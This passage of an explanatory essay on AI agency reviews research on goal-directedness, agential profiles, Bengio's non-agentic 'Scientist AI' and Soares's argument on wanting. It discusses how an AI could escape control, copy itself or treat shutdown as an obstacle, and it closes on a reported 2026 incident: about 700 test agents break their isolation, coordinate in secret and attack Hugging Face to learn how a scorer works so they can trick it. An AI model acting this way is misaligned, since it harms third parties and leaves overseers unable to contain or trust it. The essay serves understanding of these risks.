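The goal-directedness scores differed from success rates. No model built the towers perfectly when actions could go wrong, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on that task because they built about as well as their results on separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when it was their only task, but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their scores were lower.

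The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, in a similar order on a test of whether they would rebuild a 15-block tower after it fell. This supports the idea that the scores reflect something about the models and not just about one puzzle. Encouragement made only a modest difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it did not reach its estimated potential.

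Poor results could still have causes other than a lack of effort. A model might not understand how the parts of a task fit together, but Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always did. A model might also do worse because the conversation has become long. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

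All eight models are now old, and the study left out the "thinking" models of the time, which reason at length before they answer, because they kept making up the environment's replies. Most current models reason at length too. The results are therefore more useful for showing how to separate effort from ability than for judging the effort of today's models.

#### Whose goal it is

Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once could be pursuing brevity effectively, so its low score doesn't show that it lacks goals. People make a similar trade-off when they save energy on a task someone else has set them.

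A high score also doesn't show that a model has a goal of its own. A model that builds the tallest tower it can would presumably build the shortest if the prompt asked for that. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests including the instruction among the variables that the system's goal may depend on. The goal that best predicts the model's behavior might then be "do what the prompt requests", and building tall towers would only be a means to it. Dennett could count this as having a goal if it predicts the behavior well, but O'Brien would want some independence from the goals that others supplied.

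### Reading plans and looking inside

One simple way to check whether a model keeps track of its goal is to read what it writes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) had language models play Risk, a board game about conquering territory, and examined 946 plans they wrote. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Moonshot AI's Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Gemini mentioned the objective more often as it came closer to winning, and in every plan once it held at least 20 territories.

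The study treats mentioning victory in a plan as a sign of goal-directedness, but a player can pursue victory without mentioning it. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plan mentioned victory, and 4.1 on other turns. That comparison pools all the models, and most of the plans that mention victory seem to be Gemini's, so the difference may partly reflect how well Gemini plays or how far ahead it already was.

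Other researchers look for goals in a model's internal activity. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's method trains a classifier to distinguish between models trained in two different ways, one of which is supposed to produce goal-directedness. The method depends on that assumption being right and on the classifier working for systems unlike the ones it learned from.

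In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through a fully visible grid towards a goal square. It always chose an optimal move when there were no walls, but only 67% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

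The model could also handle an intermediate step, fetching a key to get through a locked door and reaching the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association from training sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

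To find out why the model made mistakes in mazes, the researchers trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity. A probe predicted whether each square contained a wall, the goal, the model itself or nothing. It was right about 70% of the time or slightly more, and on average it placed the goal within two squares of its true position. The researchers treated the resulting map as the model's beliefs about the grid.

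On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were best moves on this map. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone can't provide this kind of evidence, because a mouse with a bad map and a mouse that doesn't care may take the same wrong turn.

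The figure of 58% probably overstates the case. The model has only four moves to choose from, and more than one can be best, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the map, at about 87% against 83%. The researchers attribute this to the map forcing a single position on blurred information. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the fit rose above that for the real grid, but allowing more positions makes a match easier anyway.

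Another probe tested for plans. Using activity from after the model had reasoned about its move, it identified the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Some of this advantage might come from regularities in the routes, such as a tendency to keep going in the same direction, rather than from a plan.

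Reading a map from the model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses the map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues tried something like moving the mouse's cheese, but inside the model. They replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a run in which the goal or the model's own position was different. If the model uses the map to choose its moves, this should change them. Replacing the activity in one layer at a time, at the points where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. They consider the causal link between the map and the model's behaviour not yet established.

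## Agency as several capacities that come in degrees

When the model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes took a wrong turn, it might have had a bad map, a poor grasp of the goal or no plan. A single score for its agency wouldn't show which of these was the cause. Some philosophers and computer scientists have therefore stopped looking for one score, or for one line between agents and everything else. They describe a system by its *agential profile*. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* defines this as the extent to which the system has each of several properties relevant to agency.

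### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, offer seven capacities in place of a definition:

- *Representation*: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the things it could do.
- *Goal-directedness*: having or acquiring goals, and using energy or thought to achieve them.
- *Expectation*: combining representation with goals to estimate how valuable each available behaviour would be.
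- *Decision-making*: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those estimates or some other criterion.
- *Planning and self-monitoring*: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
- *Learning*: noticing when an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising its expectations.
- *Autonomy*: exercising the other six more or less independently, without outside control.

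Each capacity comes in degrees, so Chai and Railton picture an agent as a point in a space with many dimensions. More sophisticated agents also have capacities such as memory of past events, communication and self-reflection.

Chai and Railton's example of a low profile in nature is the larva of a sponge. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a coral reef to anchor itself. Their mechanical example is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering at random, checks for dust now and then, and turns itself on or off depending on what it finds. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but it doesn't use information about its surroundings to get anything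 done.

They therefore think that some systems are agents and others are not, but they don't say where the dividing line is. They say a motion-sensitive light switch has "the minimal dimension of agency" because it starts a fixed response to a stimulus, but add that we don't credit it with much agency.

### Lists made for different jobs

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2024) proposes five dimensions of agency for comparing AI systems with each other and with animals, partly to help work out which of them might have moral status or seek power. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without somebody else's help), planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them, though Dung leaves open whether a less demanding condition would also be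 enough. Intentionality alone roughly covers Davidson's whole theory of agency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) wrote *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* for people who make rules about AI. They compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. In August 2026 they published a version in *Nature*, *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, intended as guidance for developers, policymakers and the public.

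Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to be able to limit a language model agent's agency separately from its intelligence. They propose three dimensions:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences from one task to another.
- *Independent operation* is how far it gets without asking people for guidance.
- *Goal persistence* is whether it keeps pursuing a goal, by other means if necessary, when its first approach fails.

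Boddy and Joseph hope to measure all three dimensions from a model's internal activity and turn each one up or down, but they haven't tested this yet. If it works, an agent that helps run a power grid might be persistent without being rigid or independent. They don't claim that these three are enough.

Boddy and Joseph's list gives very different results from Chai and Railton's, in which agency and intelligence develop together. By their standard, a persistent program with little ability could have more agency than a brilliant planner that asks permission at every step. But Boddy and Joseph don't fully separate agency from intelligence, because a system needs some intelligence to find another way round an obstacle.

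In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) built a typology to help organisations assess AI products. They condensed 21 characteristics from twelve survey papers into ten dimensions, then merged self-evaluation with reasoning, merged interactivity with the range of possible actions, and dropped memory as a separate dimension because its types overlap. After further revisions, they had eight dimensions. These changes are sensible ways to make the typology easier to use, but they give us no reason to think that agency itself has eight parts.

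### Autonomy, efficacy and generality

All of these lists include autonomy or something close to it, but it isn't clear that autonomy is part of agency. Chai and Railton say that only their other six capacities help to identify which systems are agents. This may be because, under their definition, a system without those six would have nothing to exercise independently. Dung's minimum for autonomy is that a system can start its own behaviour. A program that plays a video game can do this, but ChatGPT has to wait for a prompt. For a high level of autonomy, he also requires the system to rely more on what it has learned and less on what its designer built in.

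*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) points out that a capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. If a firm changes a setting so that its agent no longer has to ask, the agent's autonomy increases sharply, although its parameters, tools and memory stay the same. Anthropic studies the autonomy of its coding agent, Claude Code, using measures such as how long it runs without human intervention and what triggers interruptions. The results must depend partly on how cautious the users are.

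Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, illustrate how easily the terms "agency" and "autonomy" are conflated. They gave each of about 160 people one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts for money. They say the stories vary the AI's agency, but acknowledge that they varied only one part of it, autonomy. Participants rated how much the AI and its user had each caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

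| Who chose what | AI | User |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 80 | 51 |
| The AI chose the goal and the method | 78 | 48 |

The rating of the AI rose when the AI chose the method, but didn't change significantly when it also chose the goal. These results describe how people assign causes and don't settle what agency is, but they suggest we should distinguish a system that chooses its own means from one that chooses its own ends.

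A system's ability to carry on without help is also different from its permission to do so, which depends on its situation and is not one of its capacities. For example, a prisoner is as much an agent as his guard, although he is free to do far less.

Efficacy raises the same problem. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency, even though they score highly on his other dimensions. This seems right only if "agency" means exercising a capacity rather than having it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a single model's efficacy can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. They suggest empowerment as one measure of efficacy, whereas Wilson and colleagues use it to distinguish levels of agency as a whole. Chai and Railton leave efficacy off their list.

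Of these lists, only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's makes generality a separate dimension, and they admit that not all the definitions they surveyed mention it. Chai and Railton treat it as a matter of scope, distinguishing specialist agents from generalist ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have good reasons to want regulators to track generality, since a general system could spread risks from one industry to another and displace more workers. But these reasons don't show that a system acts more fully in any one task because it can do others.

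### Profiles of the seven test cases

Chai and Railton don't give a scale for their capacities, so the entries below are rough judgements based on their definitions. A question mark means the entry is open to serious dispute.

| | Representation | Goals | Expectation | Decisions | Planning | Learning | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | low | low? | none | low | none | none | high? |
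| *E. coli* | low | medium | none? | low | none | none? | high |
| Digger wasp | medium | medium | low? | medium | low? | low? | high |
| Chess program | high? | high | high | high | high | none? | medium |
| Language model, one question | high? | medium? | low? | medium | medium | low? | low |
| Language model agent | high? | medium? | medium? | high | high | medium? | medium? |
| Company | high? | high? | high? | high? | high? | high? | high? |

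By Bennett's argument, it is doubtful that a thermostat has a goal, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. It runs unattended for years, but it has almost no capacities to exercise.

*E. coli* doesn't form expectations, because it compares present sugar levels with past ones without estimating what will happen if it tumbles. Its receptors adjust to new sugar levels, but this resets their sensitivity and doesn't correct a prediction.

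A digger wasp may inspect her nest because she expects that something could be blocking it, or she may just be following a routine. Looking after several nests in one day resembles planning, but it might only require remembering the state of each nest. If she stops inspecting after several rounds, she may have learned that the inspection is unnecessary, or she may have stopped responding to a repeated trigger.

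A chess program represents the board perfectly and nothing else. It usually stays fixed during a game, but some programs, such as AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against themselves.

People disagree about how much a language model represents and whether it has goals. The entries for representation and goals are the same in both rows because the model's parameters are the same. The model can write down the likely results of different options, which may or may not amount to expecting them. It can use a correction within a conversation but loses it afterwards. The agent version also sees the results of its own actions, which gives it more to form expectations about and learn from. Its autonomy depends on what its users allow.

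Every entry for the company depends on whether the capacities of its staff are also capacities of the company. Chai and Railton accept that an organised group made up of agents can itself be an agent.

### Why the profiles don't form a ranking

Dung counts one system as having more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule places the company above everything else in the table, the wasp above the bacterium, the bacterium above the thermostat, and the language model agent above the same model answering one question. The other 11 of the 21 pairs can't be ranked. The thermostat, for example, doesn't rank below either version of the language model, because it has more autonomy.

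If we remove autonomy from the table, we can rank 8 of those 11 pairs. The other 3 all involve the chess program, which scores below the wasp and both versions of the language model on learning. If we also count what programs learn in training, the chess program and the language model score high on learning, and we can rank everything in the table, with the chess program and the company tied at the top. The rest, from lowest to highest, are the thermostat, the bacterium, the wasp, the language model answering one question and the language model agent.

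The ranking gives a chess program more agency than a language model agent that can repair software or organise a trip, because the table has no column for generality. Few people would accept that result. Different entries in the table would change the details, but whether agency forms a single scale seems to depend heavily on the two properties that least clearly belong to agency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own scores don't form a ranking either. They assessed four systems, including a driverless car from the company Waymo.

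| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

They don't add up these levels. Adding them would give the Waymo car 14 and Claude 13. If generality had three times the weight of each other dimension, Claude would have 19 and the car 18. Any such total assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is worth the same in autonomy as in goal complexity, although the levels only give an order. It also assumes that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another.

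Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already make this kind of trade-off within efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Minor influence on physical things, moderate influence through human intermediaries and near-total control of a simulation all count as level 3. They call this a heuristic and say its weightings may need to change depending on the use. A regulator could reasonably choose weights that reflect the harm a system might do, but the total would then measure risk, so calling it risk would be clearer.

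### Whether a list is a theory

Defining agency as seven capacities leaves open why those seven belong together. Chai and Railton answer that they form a "functional kind", meaning roughly that we can group them by what they do when they work together. Representation and goals make expectations possible. The system compares its expectations when it decides and corrects them when it learns, and what it learns changes its later decisions. A system with all these capacities can pursue a goal over time as its circumstances change.

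They think this also helps explain how agency could evolve from parts that weren't agents. Even a weak version helps an organism survive and reproduce, as the sponge larva shows, and evolution could then build on it.

This is the beginning of a theory, because it explains what each capacity contributes. It would be less convincing if the capacities often occurred apart, so it matters whether one can exist without another. It also doesn't explain why there are exactly seven. Memory, for instance, isn't one of them, although carrying out a plan seems to require some kind of memory, and Chai and Railton mention it among the components of most modern AI agents. And if the other capacities belong together because they help a system pursue goals, goal-directedness is more than just another item on the list.

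Dung defends his list by its usefulness, and leaves open whether that is a sign that it captures what agency is. He assumes that artificial agents are possible in principle, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how they differ from one another. This assumption is reasonable for his purpose, but it means his account can't be used as an argument against Jaeger, who denies that any algorithm could be an agent. Jaeger could accept every entry in an AI system's profile and say that the profile shows only how closely the system resembles an agent.

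### Small agents and parts of agents

Dung thinks that an agent must have at least minimal goal-directedness. A robot that chooses its movements at random starts its own behaviour and affects the world, but it isn't pursuing anything. A pocket calculator isn't an agent either, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also exclude anything that has no goal or can't affect its environment. Crook considers some goal-directedness a plausible requirement.

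So there is still a line between agents and non-agents, at the bottom of one dimension. Dung follows Dennett on what it takes to have a goal, and so still has the old problem of explaining why trivial goals don't count.

A low score on every capacity is also different from a high score on a few. Chai and Railton mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. People don't usually call it an agent because it only makes predictions. Suppose we score each capacity from 0 to 3. The sponge larva might get 1 for representation, 1 for goals and 1 for decisions, while AlphaFold gets 3 for representation and 0 for the rest. Both total 3, but only the larva senses something, pursues something and acts.

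Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would give AlphaFold a zero, but it would also give the larva a zero, because the larva can't plan. Whichever formula we use, we first have to decide which capacities an agent can do without. "Partial agency" can describe a simple but complete agent, like the larva, or a highly developed part of an agent, like AlphaFold, and these are likely to behave very differently.

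Crook argues that an uneven profile can be dangerous in a way that a total score would hide. His example is a program that recommends videos and has learned to maximise viewing time. He rates it high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. He rates it low to moderate on autonomy and on coordinating its behaviour over time, and very low on embodiment and self-reflection. People recognise agents partly by their bodies and self-started movement, so a runner will be careful around a growling dog but may not notice that the program's recommendations are keeping her from going to bed early as planned. Crook's ratings are rough estimates, and this explanation of digital addiction would be stronger with evidence that people resist such a program better once they see it as an agent.

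## Whether the parts of agency can be separated

Crook's video program has some of an agent's capacities and lacks others. A forum post from 2024 argues that people can also deliberately build the parts of an agent separately and connect them afterwards, and that they have long done something similar without AI. It divides agency into four components: goals, means of acting, awareness of the situation, and the ability to plan. Someone who would like a cup of tea has a goal. She has hands and legs to act with, knows where she is and where the kettle is, and can work out that she should go downstairs and put it on. In a person these components may be too entangled to pick out one by one, but they don't all have to belong to the same person or machine.

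### Borrowing the missing parts

The post describes four arrangements in which somebody with a goal gets other components from a helper.

| Arrangement | The person with the goal also supplies | The helper supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | Awareness, means of acting | Plans | A coach whose client describes her problem and then acts on the advice |
| Planning oracle | Means of acting | Awareness, plans | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes a treatment to follow at home |
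| Agentic tool | A broad view of why the task matters | Means of acting, detailed plans, local awareness | A web designer working from a client's brief |
| Autonomous agent acting for another | Nothing | Awareness, plans, means of acting | An executor carrying out a dead woman's will |

A company fits the planning oracle arrangement. As a legal entity, it has a goal, making money for its shareholders, and the formal power to sign documents, but it depends on its board of directors for knowledge and planning. A language model answering one question is usually a planning adviser, since the user describes the situation and decides whether to act. The same model running in a loop with tools is closer to an agentic tool.

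We can think of planning ability as a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns an action. Google Maps does this for journeys. It will plan a route to any address the user enters, but it has no preference about whether anyone arrives.

People can also plan for goals they don't have, as a householder does when she wonders how a burglar would get in. But she does this because she wants to keep burglars out, so the example doesn't show that a planner can do without goals of its own.

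In a traditional chess program, planning can be separated from the goal. If a programmer reverses the scores the program gives to positions, it will use the same search to look for ways to lose. This would work less well with AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing to win and would need retraining to become good at losing. So whether planning and goals can be separated can depend on how a system was built, even when two systems play equally well.

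An adviser's plans can be skewed even if the adviser isn't pursuing a goal. For example, some people would never suggest breaking the law, whatever the client wants. The post considers this kind of constraint much less worrying than an ulterior motive, such as a financial adviser's wish to earn commission. It also concedes that developers may find it hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it a goal.

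Separating the parts also has drawbacks. One reader pointed out that good planners often act to improve their own awareness, as when someone checks for milk before boiling the kettle. Which facts are worth checking depends on the goal, and checking them requires some means of acting. The reader therefore expected components that developed together to work better than an arbitrary mixture, and thought experience with bureaucracies supported this. Nobody has measured how much worse a mixture works.

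About a year later, one of the post's authors wrote that it had raised many more questions than it answered, and that they had made little progress since. The open questions include whether another way of dividing agency into components would be more natural and whether some components are especially hard to separate.

### Intelligence without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) want to separate the parts of agency because they fear that people could lose control of very capable AI agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose building a capable system that isn't an agent. They divide agency into intelligence (which covers both awareness and planning), affordances (the means of acting) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. In their view, a language model trained only to predict human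 text has no such preference, but usually acquires goals when its developers then train it to follow instructions and please human raters.

Their alternative, the "Scientist AI", has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over those theories:

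P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) · P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory of how a drug works has a weight of 0.7 and gives a 10% chance of liver damage, while a rival theory has a weight of 0.3 and gives a 60% chance. The combined chance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. The system should report 25% whatever happens to the drug as a result.

The argument for building it goes roughly like this:

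1. An AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, means of acting and goals all at once.
2. Training can produce great intelligence without goals, provided that every question has one correct probability and training rewards nothing except getting close to it.
3. So developers could build a highly intelligent system that wouldn't try to escape control, and scientists could still learn a great deal from it.

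The claim that escape takes all three components is plausible for a system left to itself, but it is less reassuring for a system in use, because the user may supply the missing components. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a program carry out the answers, and feed the results back in. Software that connects a model to goals, memory and tools in this way is called scaffolding. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the Scientist AI estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm and withhold the dangerous ones. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws.

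The claim about training depends on there being one correct answer, which leaves the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. But real training only approaches the correct probabilities, and the remaining errors could be harmless noise or could favour some outcome. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to shrink these errors. A prediction can also change what it predicts. If a trusted system forecasts that one candidate will win an election, voters may react in a way that makes the forecast true. A forecast that the other candidate would win might also have come true, in which case the system would have two accurate answers to choose between. Bengio and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by asking what would happen if the system didn't exist or had no influence.

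Their definition of goal-directedness also seems too broad. They say a classifier has a preference if its designer makes one category count twice as much as another. By that standard, a spam filter is goal-directed if its designer treated losing a real email as worse than letting an advertisement through. Such a filter wouldn't look for another way to deliver the email if someone blocked the usual one, whereas the systems they fear would.

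Nobody has yet shown that the design works on a large scale. By 2025, researchers had tried the methods it relies on only with short theories about narrow subjects. So the case that strong planning doesn't need goals is good in principle, but the strongest planners in use today are language models that developers have also trained to pursue goals.

### Wanting as getting round obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claims that the ability to solve long-horizon tasks requires something like desire. He was answering people who thought that language models had turned out not to want much. He uses "want" in what he calls the behaviourist sense: a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it.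 We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares begins by observing that long tasks run into trouble nobody foresaw. This is true of large engineering projects, but perhaps not of every long task. Another of his examples is writing a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. As critics replied, an author can decide on the ending, write it down, and plant hints as she goes. One critic predicted that AI systems would write such books without having goals that carried over to other situations. Designing a rocket on paper may be another exception. The argument best fits tasks in which unexpected problems keep arising.

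He then argues that a system will finish such a task reliably only if it returns to the same target after every obstacle. This is hard to dispute, but the model doesn't have to be the part that returns to the target. Suppose a manager asks a language model every morning how to get a bridge finished, given what went wrong the day before. The manager keeps pursuing the bridge, while the model only answers her questions. If she asked on Tuesday how to demolish the bridge, it would help with that instead. A short program could replace the manager by sending the model the same question every morning and carrying out the answers. The program and the model together would then want the bridge, in Soares's sense, although neither would get it built alone.

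Soares's defenders accepted cases like this. One replied that a model would be very safe if it wanted whatever its prompt told it to want, but it would still count as wanting something. The same defender added that Soares hadn't claimed the wanting would be hidden or out of control.

If wanting means returning to a target despite obstacles, then a system that can finish tasks despite obstacles wants things. Soares himself says this seems nearly tautological. That makes the argument hard to refute, but it also means we can't use it to learn where the goal is, how long it lasts, or whether an instruction could change it.

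His other claim, which is bolder and which he says he supports less, is that the target a system ends up pursuing may not be the one its developers trained it for. Early humans behaved much as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible. The invention of contraception showed that people had been pursuing other things, such as good meals and company, that used to go together with having descendants. A system that has become good at removing obstacles might also treat its developers as obstacles when they try to switch it off.

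A later review beneath the post agrees that persistence and the ability to do long tasks go together, but gives three reasons why disaster needn't follow. The system might also have a stronger desire to act with integrity. Its developers might shape what it wants so that turning on people never looks attractive. Or people might avoid building systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, for instance by keeping a person in the loop.

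That last possibility is close to what Bengio and colleagues propose, and their argument conflicts with Soares's less than it seems to. They accept that adding a goal and a loop turns their system into an agent, and Soares's argument doesn't show that a system which only answers questions must want anything. They would disagree with Soares about how much useful work such a system can do while people handle unexpected obstacles. The manager can deal with one obstacle a week but not a thousand an hour, and at that rate she will be tempted to automate her own role. Whether companies would accept the slower arrangement of keeping her in that role is an economic question.

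### What a capable agent has to know

It seems harder to remove awareness from an agent than to remove goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as the set of probabilities that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent sees the full state of the environment and can always get from any state to any other. It follows a fixed policy that takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. Goals can have several steps in order, such as going to the kitchen and then starting the dishwasher, and the number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times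 the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, for example, its chance must be at least 90% of the best possible.

The proof works by giving the agent choices and watching what it does. For example, a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70% of the time. An experimenter who doesn't know this figure lets the robot choose whether to aim for the door to open at most r times in ten pushes or more than r times. The robot must first step left if it chooses "at most" and right if it chooses "more than".

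- When r is 6, the door opens at most six times with a probability of about 0.35, so an ideal robot steps right.
- When r is 7, the door opens at most seven times with a probability of about 0.62, so it steps left.

The switch between 6 and 7 tells the experimenter that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes would narrow the range. By asking similar questions about every state and action, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole world model from the robot's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each probability p is at most

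√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and about 0.007 if it can handle 10,001. The agent may still be quite wrong about very rare events, because a small absolute error can be large compared with a tiny probability.

They also prove that an agent does not need such a model if all its goals concern what happens immediately after its first action. It only has to know which action is best, not how likely the action is to work.

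In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, and the average error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that act partly at random. For the latter, the proof requires δ to be below one half and recovers a less precise model. Cifuentes also shows that the agent must be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

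The theorem is stronger than McGregor and colleagues' finding that an observer can always attribute some beliefs to a system. An observer could attribute beliefs even to a robot that moves at random, but couldn't learn from its moves how often the door opens.

But the theorem shows very little about goals. The experimenter supplies the goal each time, so the robot needn't have one of its own. The theorem proves that a competent agent must have knowledge, but not the converse, so it doesn't rule out a system that knows a great deal and pursues nothing, which is what Bengio and colleagues want. It also doesn't show that the agent plans with its model. An enormous table listing the right move for every goal and every history would contain the same information, and an agent using it would never have to look ahead. Similarly, Arghal and colleagues found a map inside a language model but couldn't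 establish that the model used it.

In the environments it covers, the theorem does rule out general competence at long tasks without knowledge of how the environment works. That knowledge has to be somewhere in the system that produces the actions. If scaffolding around a language model looks up a map in a file before each move, the model itself may contain much less of that knowledge than the whole system does.

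### Where the agent is

Suppose a firm starts fifty copies of a language model to repair a large program. We could count several different things as the agent.

The model is a set of parameters that contains no record of what any copy does. Asking what the model wants means asking what all its copies tend to do.

A running instance is one copy of a model, with its own instructions and record of events. Two instances of the same model can have opposite goals, as when one writes a program and another tries to break it.

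The scaffolding may outlast the instance. When an instance's record becomes too long, the software can summarise it, start a fresh instance and give it the summary. The same agent is still working on the same plan if we identify the agent with the model and its scaffolding, but it has been replaced if we identify it with the instance.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the "self" an AI tries to preserve could be a set of goals rather than a particular instance. The AI might then make copies of itself, or even improved versions, as long as they shared its goals. Switching off one copy would do little to stop it.

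Finally, the fifty copies might together form an agent, as a company's staff may do. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this view of groups in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. They use a puzzle about voting to argue that a company's having such states does not just mean that most of its directors have them. Suppose three directors agree that they should build a factory if demand will rise and the loan is affordable, and otherwise not.

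| | Will demand rise? | Is the loan affordable? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but the majority's views aren't. A board that wants to act sensibly can't follow the majority on all three questions. It could vote only on demand and the loan and accept what follows, but then it would build the factory even though two of the three directors oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that we can't work out a group's attitudes by counting its members' attitudes one question at a time, even though the group's attitudes depend entirely on its members.

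The puzzle shows that a company can reach a judgement that most of its directors reject. That doesn't quite show that the company believes the judgement is true, because a spreadsheet could apply the same voting rule. The case for calling it a belief is stronger when the company acts on the judgement for years, keeps later decisions consistent with it, and corrects it when demand falls. A realist about beliefs might still ask where in the company the belief is.

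#### Seven hundred agents or one

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

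The agents coordinated closely. One agent handed out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents passed parts of their assignments to others and adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work, so that they could trick it, and not to steal the answers. They based this on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote while they worked. According to Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining in. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for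 shared equipment and passwords.

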